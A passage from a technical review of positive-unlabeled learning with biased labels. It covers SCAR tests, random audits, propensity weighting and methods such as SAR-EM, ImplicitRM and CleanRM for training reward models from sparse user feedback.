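This match reflects a general limit. In one-sample data, SCAR can explain any labeling probabilities if π is free to vary, because setting c to the highest naive score, as Elkan and Noto's estimator does, always gives valid qualities. No test can reject SCAR without some further assumption, and here the developer's value for π provides much of it. But developers often have to estimate π, and common methods for doing so assume SCAR.

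The test can also reject SCAR when it is true. Teisseyre and colleagues found that setting π too high often caused too many false alarms, because the estimated set then included bad examples. Overlap between good and bad behavior can have the same effect even when π is right. If SCAR held in the length example with π at 0.45, 74 percent of the good responses would be long, but the estimated set would be 89 percent long. The test's guarantee against false alarms assumes the estimated set exactly matches the true one.

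Wrongly concluding that SCAR holds may be a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting it. Teisseyre and colleagues note that methods that allow propensities to vary still work when SCAR holds, but methods that assume SCAR can't represent varying propensities.

#### Tests that don't need the class prior

*Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior* (He, Liang and Liu, 2026) removes the need to supply π. Its method builds several estimated positive sets, each with a different limit on the expected share of bad examples, then tests SCAR on each set and combines the results with a correction for multiple testing. The paper reports that this reliably distinguishes SCAR from SAR on synthetic and real data. Since SCAR can fit any labeling probabilities when π is unknown, the method must still rely on assumptions that let it recognize positives in the unlabeled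 pool.

Liu and colleagues instead use their two-sample model to test whether the labeled and unlabeled positives have the same distribution. They fit the model with and without requiring the distributions to match, and reject SCAR if the requirement makes the fit significantly worse. In simulations with 15 features, the test detected every departure from SCAR, even when the two groups of positives differed in only one feature. The false alarm rate fell from 10.7 percent with 1,000 examples per sample to 5.0 percent with 5,000.

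Those simulated data followed the model exactly, but real text features may not. The model also doesn't apply when bad behavior is perfectly separable from the labeled positives. Teisseyre and colleagues' test has the opposite weakness, because its estimated positive set is less accurate when good and bad behavior are hard to tell apart.

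## What extra labels make the selection measurable?

A developer who has kept the unlabeled pool can measure the selection by having people judge a random sample of it. The sample shows roughly how many good behaviors went unlabeled. With that estimate, the developer can use the existing labels to separate a behavior's quality from its chance of being labeled, which the labels alone don't allow. A few hundred extra judgments are sometimes enough.

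### The random audit

An audit has four steps.

1. Divide the behaviors into groups that may differ in propensity, such as long and short responses.
2. Draw a random sample of the unlabeled behaviors in each group.
3. Have people judge each sampled behavior as good or bad.
4. Multiply the share they judge good by the number of unlabeled behaviors in the group, which estimates the missed positives.

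The propensity of the group is then

labeled positives / (labeled positives + estimated missed positives).

In the example with 1,000 chatbot responses, suppose people audit 100 unlabeled responses of each length. The developer doesn't know the values in the second row of the table.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled responses | 280 | 558 |
| Good ones among them | 80 | 378 |
| Good ones in a typical audit of 100 | 29 | 68 |
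| Estimated missed positives | 81 | 379 |
| Labeled positives | 120 | 42 |
| Estimated propensity (95% range) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) | 0.10 (0.09–0.11) |
| Estimated quality (95% range) | 0.50 (0.45–0.55) | 0.70 (0.62–0.78) |

The two quality ranges don't overlap, so 200 judgments are enough to show that short responses are better. Extra logging could not show this.

These ranges cover only the error from auditing a sample. Chance also affects which good responses users happen to label. If each of the 420 good short responses has a 10 percent chance of a label, the number of labels will typically vary by about 6 either way. Even auditing every response would narrow the underlying propensity only to between about 0.07 and 0.13.

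The audit doesn't require a theory of why users label what they do. Its result is the correct average for the group even if users favor responses for reasons that the features don't capture (SNAR). Unlike reweighting, it can also find good behavior that users never label, such as clarifying questions.

The calculation is different for two-sample data, because the number of labeled positives depends only on how many someone collected. The developer can still get the ratio e(x)/c by auditing the learner's own behavior and comparing its successes with the demonstrations.

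### How many behaviors to audit

The cost depends mostly on how common good behavior is in the unlabeled pool. If a share p of the pool is good, estimating the number of missed positives with a relative standard error of r takes about

(1 − p) / (p · r²)

judgments, provided that the pool is much larger than the sample. With r at 20 percent, this gives the following numbers.

| Good share of the unlabeled pool | Judgments needed |
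|---|---|
| 50% | 25 |
| 10% | 225 |
| 1% | 2,475 |
| 0.1% | about 25,000 |

When good behavior is rare, the auditors have to find about 25 good examples, however many bad ones they must read on the way.

Suppose a curator labeled 500 good answers and left 100,000 unlabeled, of which 1 percent are good. The true propensity is 500/1,500, or one third. An audit of 100 unlabeled answers has a 37 percent chance of finding no good ones, which would give an estimated propensity of 1. But up to about 3 percent of the unlabeled answers could still be good, so the propensity could be as low as 0.14.

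Rare labels don't cause the same difficulty. If half of the chatbot replies without a heart are good, 100 judgments are enough to estimate that share to within about 10 percent of its value. A log with millions of replies also contains plenty of hearts, even if few replies get one.

The error also matters less when few good behaviors are unlabeled. The relative error in the propensity e is 1 − e times the relative error in the number of unlabeled good behaviors. If users label 90 percent of the good responses, a 20 percent error in the number of unlabeled ones changes the propensity by about 2 percent.

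### What an audit can get wrong

Auditors may share the selectors' preference for long responses. If they reject half of the good short ones, they would find 34 good short responses in 100 instead of 68, and the estimated quality of short responses would fall from 0.70 to 0.39. Long responses would again appear better, and the audit would seem to confirm it. Larger samples wouldn't help, because the auditors would keep making the same mistake. Written criteria or checkable outcomes protect better against this bias.

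The choice of groups also matters, because an audit that ignored length would recover only the label frequency c, which can't correct the ranking. A developer can split a random sample into finer groups afterwards, but 100 short responses spread over 20 topics average only five per topic. Comparing many splits will also turn up some differences by chance, so it is better to choose the important groups beforehand and sample enough from each.

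The results may not carry over to another model. Suppose half of a new model's good short responses are clarifying questions, which users never label, and the rest resemble the old ones. The propensity of good short responses then drops from 0.10 to 0.05, although users behave as they did before. Training against a reward model also changes what the language model writes, so an audit done before training can be out of date by the end.

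### Judging the same answer more than once

When good answers are rare, even a low rate of wrong approvals can badly inflate an audit's estimate of missed positives. In the curator's pool, where 1 percent of the answers are good, auditors who also approve 2 percent of the bad ones will approve about 3 percent in total, which would triple the estimate. If an answer needs approval from two auditors whose mistakes are independent, wrong approvals fall to 0.04 percent of the bad answers. Requiring two approvals also excludes some good answers, so the developer should check how often auditors approve answers that are clearly good.

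Annotators can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a reply that offers practical help with one that offers sympathy, and reasonable annotators could prefer either. For such answers, the share of judges who approve is an estimate of quality, and it shows the disagreement that a single verdict hides.

Repeat labeling can give a rough estimate of the propensity without an audit. If two people independently search the same pool, the share of the second person's picks that the first also picked estimates the first person's propensity. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. If each person labels 60 percent of the 200 good long responses, the first person will also have picked about 72 of the second person's 120, and 72/120 gives the correct propensity of 0.60.

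The method fails when both people favor the same things, because their picks overlap more and the search seems more thorough than it was. If they have the propensities in the example and the developer doesn't separate long responses from short ones, about 76 of the 162 picks overlap. The estimated propensity is then 0.47 instead of 0.26, and the estimated number of good responses is 344 instead of 620.

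### Showing items at random

Recommender systems provide the best real measurements of selection because some services have shown users items chosen at random. The standard example is a 2006 study of Yahoo!'s LaunchCast radio service, described in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012). The researchers asked users to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and compared these ratings with those the same people had given during normal use. Ratings of four and five stars were several times rarer among the random songs.

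The researchers also asked users how often they rate songs that they love, hate or feel neutral about. Then they used random ratings from 400 users to estimate the chance that a user had rated a song, given their opinion of it. In the table, one star means "hate" and five means "love".

| Opinion of the song | Users who said they rate such songs "very often" | Measured chance that a user had rated it |
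|---|---|---|
| Hate | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love | 94% | 22.5% |

A user was about 16 times as likely to have rated a song they loved as one they hated. The survey answers suggest a much smaller gap, and that users are much more likely to rate songs they hate than songs they feel neutral about. Both results can be right, because the survey asked what users do when they hear a song, which is m(x) in the earlier notation. The measured figures also include j(x), the chance that they hear it at all, and LaunchCast users could steer their stations towards music they liked.

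Different standards in the two settings probably don't explain the gap. In about 1,700 cases, users rated a song they had already rated in normal use, and the two ratings agreed well. But only the songs were chosen at random. Users joined the study by clicking a link, and the main analysis kept only those with at least ten earlier ratings.

The measurements also improved prediction. When Marlin and colleagues fixed the propensities at the measured values, their model's average error on random songs was 0.71 stars, compared with 1.21 for a model that ignored selection. When they let the model adjust the propensities, its error was still lower than that of the model that ignored selection but much higher than 0.71, even with the measured values as a strong starting assumption. It tended to treat nearly all the missing ratings as two-star ratings.

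The public version of these data is called Yahoo! R3. *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) measured how unevenly its ratings are spread over songs, using the Gini index, which is 0 when every song has the same number of ratings. The index is 0.56 for the ratings users chose to give and 0.08 for the ratings of randomly chosen songs.

#### A larger dataset, and its limits

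The much larger *KuaiRand* dataset (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) comes from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which replaced some recommended videos with random ones for about two weeks without telling users. It has about 1.19 million random insertions, drawn from 7,583 videos and shown to 27,285 users, and it records 12 kinds of reaction.

Comparing the random videos with the recommended ones is hard. *When Category Means Move* (2026) points out that one common version of KuaiRand keeps only recommendations of videos from the random pool, so its "normal" data cover only part of what users saw. To compare the same people and videos over time, the paper's audit kept only about half of the users in the normal data. Its results don't apply to the other users without further assumptions.

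#### Limiting the cost to users

Random items are usually worse than recommended ones, so companies show few of them. *Causal Transfer Random Forest* (2020) reports that Bing Ads fully randomized its choices on less than 1 percent of live traffic because random choices were much worse for users.

A less demanding option is to randomize unevenly and record the probabilities. In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014), a search engine always kept its top candidate and included each of the others with a known probability that rose with its score. Running this for a week on a small fraction of users produced about 15 million records. Because the probabilities were known, the researchers could later weight each result by the inverse of its probability of appearing.

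The same method lets an audit use fewer labels when good answers are rare. The developer samples promising answers more often, then weights each sampled answer to correct for the uneven sampling. Every answer still needs some chance of selection, and using the naive score to identify promising answers is risky because it undervalues the kinds of answers that users neglect.

A chatbot could sometimes show a randomly chosen candidate reply instead of the one with the highest score, or ask for a rating after randomly chosen replies. Some users would ignore the request, though, and those who answered might not be typical.

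### Recording who saw what

Even without randomization, a log of what people saw can separate a good item that users ignored from one that never reached them. Kato and colleagues study this as learning from positive, unlabeled and exposure data. Their method assumes that users label every good item they see, and it divides the labeling probability by θ(x), the chance that a user saw an item with features x:

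y(x) = s(x)/θ(x).

This works only if, among items with the same features, good ones were no more likely to be seen than bad ones. A recommender that chooses items using information missing from the log would break this assumption.

Suppose users saw only 60 percent of the long responses in the example and 10 percent of the short ones, and labeled every good response they saw. Dividing by these shares gives the true qualities. But if users saw all 1,000 responses and didn't label most of the good ones, θ is 1 and the division changes nothing. Exposure logs measure j(x), but chatbot users see nearly every reply they ask for, so most of the selection in chatbot data is probably in m(x).

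Keeping exposures and labels in one log helps. Advertisers often store them separately for privacy reasons, so they can only estimate the two rates and combine them. If the records are linked, an item that someone saw and didn't label is a true negative under the same assumptions, and ordinary supervised learning on the seen items works. In an experiment on handwritten digits with simulated exposure, Kato and colleagues got 97.6 percent accuracy from supervised learning when 70 percent of the records were linked, compared with 92.3 percent from their method for separate logs. With only 10 percent linked, supervised learning got 93.7 percent and their method got 94.5 percent.

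The meaning of a missing reaction also depends on the screen. On one Kuaishou screen, users click a thumbnail to watch a video, so not clicking suggests a lack of interest. On another, videos start without a click, so viewing time is the more useful signal. A log that doesn't record which screen the user saw would mix the two cases.

Developers control their annotation tools, so they can also ask annotators why they skipped an answer. The options could be "bad", "good, but I already marked one like it" and "didn't read it". The first is a negative label, the second is a missed positive, and the third gives no information about quality. These reasons are self-reports, so it makes sense to include some of the skipped answers in the audit.

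### Test sets drawn at random

Biased selection can also spoil the test of a finished model. In their benchmark of PU algorithms, Wang and colleagues found that researchers often choose settings using a validation set with true negatives, which a real PU developer wouldn't have. They recommend alternatives, including proxy accuracy, that need only labeled positives and unlabeled data. In one-sample data, the estimated accuracy is

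2π · (share of labeled positives accepted) + (share of all behaviors rejected) − π.

The formula omits the final π because it is the same for every model. It relies on SCAR because it uses the labeled positives to represent all good behavior. In the 1,000-response example, it picks the wrong model even with the correct π of 0.62.

| Model | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only long responses | 90% | 38% |
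| Accepts only short responses | 10% | 62% |

A test on 200 responses drawn at random from all 1,000 would usually give figures within 7 points of the true ones. The developer may not need new judgments, because the audit can serve as a test set. Each audited long response represents 2.8 unlabeled ones and each audited short response represents 5.58, so they are weighted by those numbers, while each labeled response has a weight of 1.

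The LaunchCast study shows the same problem in real data. As Marlin and colleagues increased the complexity of the model that ignored selection, its fit to the ratings users had chosen to give improved, but its error on random songs rose slightly. Testing on user-chosen ratings could easily have made the more complex model look better.

The judgments used for testing should be separate from those used to estimate propensities or choose settings. Marlin and colleagues estimated propensities from 400 users and tested on 5,000 others. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (2023) split the random part of Yahoo! R3 into 10 percent for training, 10 percent for choosing settings and 80 percent for testing.

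### Trusted labels in reward modeling

No reward-modeling study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have audited a random sample of a real unlabeled pool. CleanRM comes closest. It uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often the feedback on each response is wrong, because noisy feedback alone generally can't determine these rates. CleanRM allows good responses to get negative feedback, with a probability that corresponds to 1 − e(x), and bad responses to get positive feedback, which the PU assumption rules out.

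Pan and colleagues used three public datasets in which every response has a rating. They kept the true labels for 5 percent of the training data and flipped some of the others, at rates that varied between responses. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model predicted the labels less accurately than always guessing the average would.

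| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the errors | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Best method without trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM, one error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Assuming one error rate for everything, which resembles an audit without groups, removed 46 to 75 percent of CleanRM's improvement. Trusted labels didn't guarantee a good result either. Of the eight older methods that used them, five scored 0.12 or less on HelpSteer, well below the best method without trusted labels.

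The errors were simulated, so the experiment can't show how real users select. For real products, Pan and colleagues suggest getting the trusted labels from repeated annotation or "targeted expert auditing". A targeted audit has its own selection problem, because if experts check only the doubtful cases, the share they approve is a poor guide to the rest of the pool unless the developer knows how likely each response was to be checked.

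Other recent work also estimates the selection instead of measuring it. In their study of copied replies, Wang and colleagues chose the propensities and tested against the original labels. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues) reweights user feedback by an estimated probability that the user responds.

Xu and colleagues came closest to an audit on real data in their work on TinyV. They had two language models rejudge all the correctly formatted math answers that an automatic checker had rejected. This is more thorough than checking a sample, and it was practical because models did the rejudging. The math questions also had reference answers, which are seldom available for chatbot replies.

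## Which corrections work, and how well?

A developer who knows how likely each kind of good behavior is to be labeled (its propensity) can remove the selection bias by reweighting the data. Few developers know these propensities, so most corrections estimate them from the labels or rely on some other assumption instead. In experiments, models trained with these corrections often beat models that ignore the bias, but usually on data where the researchers designed the selection process themselves.

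### Propensity weighting

If a good behavior has probability e of being labeled, each labeled one represents 1/e good behaviors. All but one of these are in the unlabeled pool, where a naive model counts them as bad. Bekker and colleagues correct for this by counting each labeled behavior 1/e times as good and 1 − 1/e times as bad. The second weight is negative, so it cancels out the good behaviors that are wrongly counted as bad. Each unlabeled behavior counts once as bad.

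A good behavior gets a label with probability e, so its expected loss is

e · [(1/e) · ℓ₊ + (1 − 1/e) · ℓ₋] + (1 − e) · ℓ₋ = ℓ₊.

A bad behavior never gets a label, so it always contributes ℓ₋. The expected total is therefore the same as if the developer knew every verdict. With the true propensities, the weights give the right answer in the 1,000-response example.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
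| Labeled responses | 120 | 42 |
| Propensity, e | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Weight as a good example, 1/e | 1.67 | 10 |
| Weight as a bad example, 1 − 1/e | −0.67 | −9 |
| Total good weight | 200 | 420 |
| Total bad weight | 280 − 80 = 200 | 558 − 378 = 180 |
| Estimated quality | 0.50 | 0.70 |

#### When the propensity is wrong

If the developer uses an estimate ê in place of e, the loss on each good behavior is off by

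(1 − e/ê) · (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)

on average, and the estimated quality becomes y(x)e(x)/ê(x). Setting ê to the label frequency c everywhere gives back the standard PU correction with all its bias.

If the developer estimates the propensity of short responses as 0.2 instead of 0.1, the estimated quality of short responses falls to 0.35, and long responses rank first again. An estimate of 0.05 would raise it to an impossible 1.4. Overestimates do limited harm because the estimated propensity ê can't exceed 1, where the result equals the naive score. The error from underestimates has no such limit, and Bekker and colleagues expect them to cause more bias.

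Fairly large errors in the estimated propensities can leave the ranking unchanged. Long responses truly have 6 times the propensity of short ones, but short responses stay ahead as long as the developer's estimate of that ratio is above 4.3. Multiplying every propensity by the same wrong factor doesn't change the ranking.

#### When the propensity is small

Small propensities make the estimate noisy. If N good behaviors have propensity e, the estimated number of them has a relative standard error of

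√((1 − e)/(Ne)),

which for small e is about one over the square root of the number of labels. In the example, the error is 6 percent for long responses and 15 percent for short ones. Getting it down to 10 percent takes about 100 labels in a group. If users give a heart to one good reply in 500, that means 50,000 good replies of that kind.

Unequal weights also make the labels less informative. The 162 weighted labels in the example are about as informative as 85 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for weighted samples. Capping large weights would reduce the noise but restore some of the bias. A cap of 5 would halve the estimated number of good short responses to 210 and reverse the ranking.

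Bekker and colleagues bound the random error using the number of examples and the largest possible loss, but not the propensity. Their bound is too small when the weights are large. Suppose a model rejects 1,000 good replies, each with a 0.2 percent chance of a heart, and each mistake has a loss of 1. According to the bound, the estimated average loss should be within 0.043 of the true value, 1, at least 95 percent of the time. But each heart adds 0.5 to the estimate, so the estimate is that close only if there are exactly two hearts, which has a probability of 27 percent.

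### Normalized weights

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, reduce the damage from bad propensity estimates by making the weights sum to 1:

ωᵢ = (1/eᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/eⱼ).

These weights then replace the equal weights that the unbiased PU risk normally gives labeled positives. An error that shrinks every propensity by the same factor cancels out, but the developer has to supply the class prior π. In the example, long responses make up 74 percent of the labeled positives, but their weights add up to 32 percent of the total, which is their true share of good responses.

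The original 2023 version, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, called this estimator unbiased. The 2026 revision says that only the unnormalized weights give an unbiased estimate when the propensities are known. Normalization adds an error that disappears as the sum of 1/e over the labeled positives approaches the true number of good behaviors.

PUe's method of estimating the propensity is a bigger concern for alignment data. It trains a network to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones, with a penalty that keeps the sum of its outputs close to the number of labels. With enough data, such a network learns the labeling probability s(x), which equals the propensity only where every behavior is good. The difference does little harm on clear photographs, where the features nearly determine the class. In the length example, the network would learn labeling probabilities of 0.30 and 0.07, and weighting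 by their inverses would give both long and short responses an estimated quality of 0.62. The correction would remove the false preference for long responses, but also all the information about quality.

The experiments used images, and for the first two datasets the researchers chose how unevenly to label the different kinds of positive example. In the photographs, for example, one of four kinds of vehicle supplied 72 percent of the labels and another only 3 percent. The table shows the accuracy of non-negative PU learning with and without the weights.

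| Dataset | No weights | Estimated propensities | True propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87.8% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 82.5% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Alzheimer's scans | 69.2% | 69.4% | unknown |

The estimated weights raised accuracy by 0.2 to 7.6 points across four PU methods and all three datasets. The smallest gains were mostly on the scans, the only dataset whose selection the researchers had not designed. On the digits, weighting without normalization reached 91.0 percent accuracy, so most of the improvement came from the weights rather than from normalization.

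### Estimating quality and propensity together

SAR-EM, Bekker and colleagues' method for unknown propensities, fits one model of quality and one of propensity. It uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the missing verdicts and refitting the models to those estimates.

1. Train a first quality model with the unlabeled behaviors treated as bad, and use its predictions to fit a first propensity model.
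2. Estimate the chance that each unlabeled behavior is good, which is y(1 − e)/(1 − ye). Labeled behaviors have a chance of 1.
3. Refit the quality model. Each behavior appears once as good and once as bad, with weights equal to the estimated chances.
4. Refit the propensity model to predict the labels, weighting each behavior by its chance of being good.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit and the propensities stop changing.

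With the true values for long responses, step 2 gives 0.2/0.7, or 29 percent, which matches the 80 good responses among the 280 unlabeled ones. But the procedure can stop at any pair of models whose product is s(x), including the pair with quality and propensity swapped. SAR-EM therefore requires knowing which features affect the propensity, and there have to be fewer of these than the quality model uses.

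Bekker and colleagues tested SAR-EM on eight public datasets, covering text, images and tables. They added up to four artificial yes-or-no features that determined the propensity, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and specified these features for SAR-EM. Over 25 runs per dataset, SAR-EM ranked examples significantly better than the naive model and two methods that assume SCAR.

The naive model sometimes beat the SCAR methods, so a partial correction can be worse than none. Bekker and colleagues explain that a SCAR method tries to accept the right share of examples. If it fills that share from the wrong region, it accepts bad examples and rejects good ones. The naive model accepts fewer examples, so it mostly errs by rejecting good ones.

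SAR-EM's propensity estimates had a mean squared error below 0.1 on every dataset except one about mushrooms, and often close to zero. An error below 0.1 was easy to achieve, because the true propensities were all between 0.2 and 0.8, so guessing 0.5 every time would have given an error of at most 0.09.

The procedure works best when the features clearly separate good from bad. When they don't, Bekker and colleagues recommend keeping the estimated propensities and retraining the quality model with propensity weights.

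### ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues apply a similar idea to reward models in ImplicitRM, their method for learning from copied replies. It sorts replies into the four combinations of preference and action, and only the first combination in the table produces a copy. The counts show how the 1,000 responses would divide if, among responses of the same length, the disposition to react did not depend on quality.

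| Group | Likes the reply | Disposed to react | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | 120 | 42 |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | 120 | 18 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | 80 | 378 |
| Negative and passive | No | No | 80 | 162 |

A language model with frozen weights turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers. Two small networks read the list. One predicts preference, Y, and serves as the reward model, and the other predicts action, T. For a reply that nobody copied, the chances of the three possible groups are

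- negative and active: (1 − Y)T / (1 − YT),
- positive and passive: Y(1 − T) / (1 − YT),
- negative and passive: (1 − Y)(1 − T) / (1 − YT).

The implementation adds a tiny constant to each for stability. If φ stands for these chances, with the first group's chance set to 1 for a copied reply, the two losses are

L_preference = −(φ_PA + φ_PP) · ln Y − (φ_NA + φ_NP) · ln(1 − Y),

L_action = −(φ_PA + φ_NA) · ln T − (φ_PP + φ_NP) · ln(1 − T),

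averaged over all replies. PA is the positive and active group, and the other subscripts follow the same pattern. Each training step calculates the chances, holds them fixed and updates both networks.

#### How it differs from SAR-EM

ImplicitRM's update for preference is the same as SAR-EM's update for quality, because the chance of being positive and passive equals y(1 − e)/(1 − ye) from step 2. For the other update, SAR-EM fits the propensity mainly to behaviors that are probably good and uses their actual labels, whereas ImplicitRM fits the action network to every reply. When a reply is probably bad, the target is close to the network's own current estimate. This may slow learning, but ImplicitRM can still stop at the same points as SAR-EM, anywhere the two estimates multiply to s(x).

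SAR-EM separates quality from propensity by restricting the features of the propensity model. ImplicitRM gives both networks the same input and architecture, and swapping Y and T only swaps their losses. If the networks started identical, they would receive identical updates and could only end at Y = T = √s(x), which in the length example gives the same wrong order as the naive model. In practice, the networks usually start from different random weights, but the losses don't determine which one learns quality.

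Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. But the two networks produce those estimates, so the guarantee applies only if the reward model is already correct or close to it. The theorem doesn't show that training will correct a reward model that starts out inaccurate.

#### What the experiments simulated

The experiments used the same three rated datasets as the CleanRM experiments. Wang and colleagues split the ratings at the median into good and bad, then hid some of the labels. They set the probability of action to 0.5^(1 − Y*), where Y* is the true preference, and adjusted the share of labeled positives by adding or removing labels at random.

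If Y* is the rating after the split, the formula gives every good response a propensity of 1, and the random adjustment then produces SCAR data. If Y* is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1 before the split, the propensity rises with the rating. This milder kind of selection tends to preserve the ranking. In both cases, the propensity doesn't depend on length, format or type of conversation once the rating is known. The experiments therefore don't include the bias that motivates the method, such as users copying factual answers more often than equally good conversation.

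#### Results

The table gives each reward model's R² on the true test labels.

| Dataset | Naive | Best rival | ImplicitRM | Share of the gain that the rival also achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 | 83% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 | 88% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 | 86% |

The best alternatives to ImplicitRM were non-negative positive-unlabeled (PU) learning on HelpSteer, a method for noisy labels on UltraFeedback, and another PU method on PKU-SafeRLHF. None of the three accounts for how good responses were selected for labeling, so most of the gain came from no longer treating every unlabeled response as bad. Four alternatives had lower mean absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer, and two did on UltraFeedback.

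Ordinary inverse propensity weighting, which still counts unlabeled responses as bad, scored 0.055 on HelpSteer, below the naive model. Wang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of ImplicitRM, one that assumed no unlabeled responses were good and one that didn't learn the propensity. Both scored lower than the full method on all three datasets.

R² also depends on the scale of the scores. If half of all responses are good and a random half of the good ones are labeled, a naive model that separated good from bad perfectly would score them 0.5 and 0, and its R² would be only 0.5. Some of ImplicitRM's advantage may therefore come from better scaling, which doesn't help a developer choose among answers. The effect of label frequency on UltraFeedback fits this explanation. The gap between ImplicitRM and the naive model shrank from about 0.65 with a tenth of the good responses labeled to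 about 0.10 with nine-tenths labeled.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, ImplicitRM also beat the naive model with all five other language models that Wang and colleagues tried. R² rose from 0.479 to 0.755 with the smallest Qwen3 model in the test and from 0.613 to 0.806 with the largest.

#### Downstream safety tests

Wang and colleagues then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune two chatbots with reinforcement learning. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge whether the chatbots' responses to three sets of test prompts were safe. The table gives the safety scores of the 7-billion-parameter chatbot.

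| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| Best rival on each test | 90.6% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |

With the other, 4-billion-parameter chatbot, ImplicitRM beat the best rival by 2.4 to 2.8 points. The reinforcement-learning algorithm compares the rewards of four responses to the same prompt, so the scale of the rewards should matter little. These results are therefore better evidence than R² that ImplicitRM also improves the ranking.

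But the judge was instructed to count any refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. No test checked whether the chatbots still answered harmless requests. The paper also gives no error ranges for these scores, and training lasted only 20 steps, so more training could change the comparison.

### Using a second unlabeled collection

Reweighting labeled examples cannot recover a kind of good behavior that has no labels. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* presents a two-step method that gets around this by learning what bad behavior looks like in one dataset and applying it to another.

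1. Train a PU classifier on the labeled positives and a first unlabeled collection, in which the labels are representative of the good examples.
2. Weight each example in that collection by its estimated chance of being bad. The weighted collection then stands in for a set of bad examples.
3. Train a new classifier on these stand-ins and a second unlabeled collection, where good examples may look completely different.

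The last step is positive-unlabeled (PU) learning with the roles reversed, because the developer now has bad examples and an unlabeled mixture. Anything in the mixture that the bad examples can't account for must be good. A variant also reuses the original labeled positives, and a third method combines all the steps in a single loss. All three methods need the class prior (the proportion of good examples) of both collections.

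These three methods did well when only some kinds of odd digit had labels, and they also worked when the labeled and new positives came from different classes. In one test on photographs, the labeled positives were cats and dogs, the new positives were planes and cars, and the negatives were always deer and horses. Non-negative PU learning misclassified 47.5 percent of new images, compared with 11.2 to 14.9 percent for the three methods.

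Suppose an old chatbot never asked clarifying questions, and a new one often does. If users labeled a random sample of the old chatbot's good replies and bad replies haven't changed, the method would classify the questions as good even though none has a label. But if the new chatbot also asks pointless questions, the method would classify those as good too, because they don't resemble the old bad replies. Reinforcement learning changes bad behavior as well as good, so the assumption that bad replies stay the same is hard to defend for a chatbot in training. It may be safer in robotics, where a dropped cup looks much the same whatever grip the robot used.

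The assumption failed in a test on spam. The positives changed from 2005 spam to 2007 spam, and the ordinary emails also changed, from mostly company messages to mostly messages on a university server. The three methods misclassified 25 to 33 percent of the new emails, compared with 41 percent for non-negative PU learning and only 0.6 percent for a classifier given true labels for the new emails.

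### Adjusting the threshold

Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, avoid estimating propensities. They combine results from robust statistics with a new assumption about how people label, and show that this assumption is more general than several common ones. They report more accurate predictions and shorter run times than the leading methods.

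Moving the threshold can help when biased labels have distorted the scores but left the ranking intact. In the earlier example, where three kinds of answers are good 90, 60 and 30 percent of the time, a lower threshold would let a developer keep the 60 percent kind. Moving the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, so in the length example, no threshold on the naive score accepts short responses while rejecting long ones.

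### The cost of an unnecessary correction

A method that allows for varying propensities has more to estimate, which can worsen its performance when SCAR holds. To measure this effect, Teisseyre and colleagues gave every positive in seven datasets a propensity of 0.5 and compared two methods. One assumed a constant propensity and rescaled the naive scores. The other, LBE, alternated between fitting quality and fitting propensity, much like SAR-EM.

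| Dataset | Accuracy, constant propensity | Accuracy, LBE |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.969 | 0.954 |
| Wdbc | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| Banknote | 0.983 | 0.987 |
| Segment | 0.972 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.810 | 0.718 |
| USPS | 0.726 | 0.712 |
| Fashion | 0.824 | 0.816 |

The simpler method did better than LBE on four datasets, worse on two and equally well on one. Most differences were below two points, but on CIFAR-10 the unnecessary correction lowered performance by nine. LBE also took about 3 to 14 times as long to train.

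When the labeled examples were representative, the methods in *Arbitrary Positive Shift* made more errors than non-negative PU learning. On digits, they misclassified 10.0 to 11.6 percent of new images, about twice the 5.5 percent for non-negative PU learning. On photographs and newsgroup posts, their error rates were 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points higher.

The evidence conflicts on whether PUe's weights reduce accuracy when positives are labeled at random. In its developers' test on photographs, accuracy was 91.8 percent with the weights and 91.9 percent without them. In the benchmark of PU algorithms by Wang and colleagues, PUe reached 77.9 percent on one version of CIFAR-10, compared with 80.2 percent for the plain unbiased PU risk, but PUe scored higher under one of the three ways of choosing settings.

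### What the benchmark says about rankings

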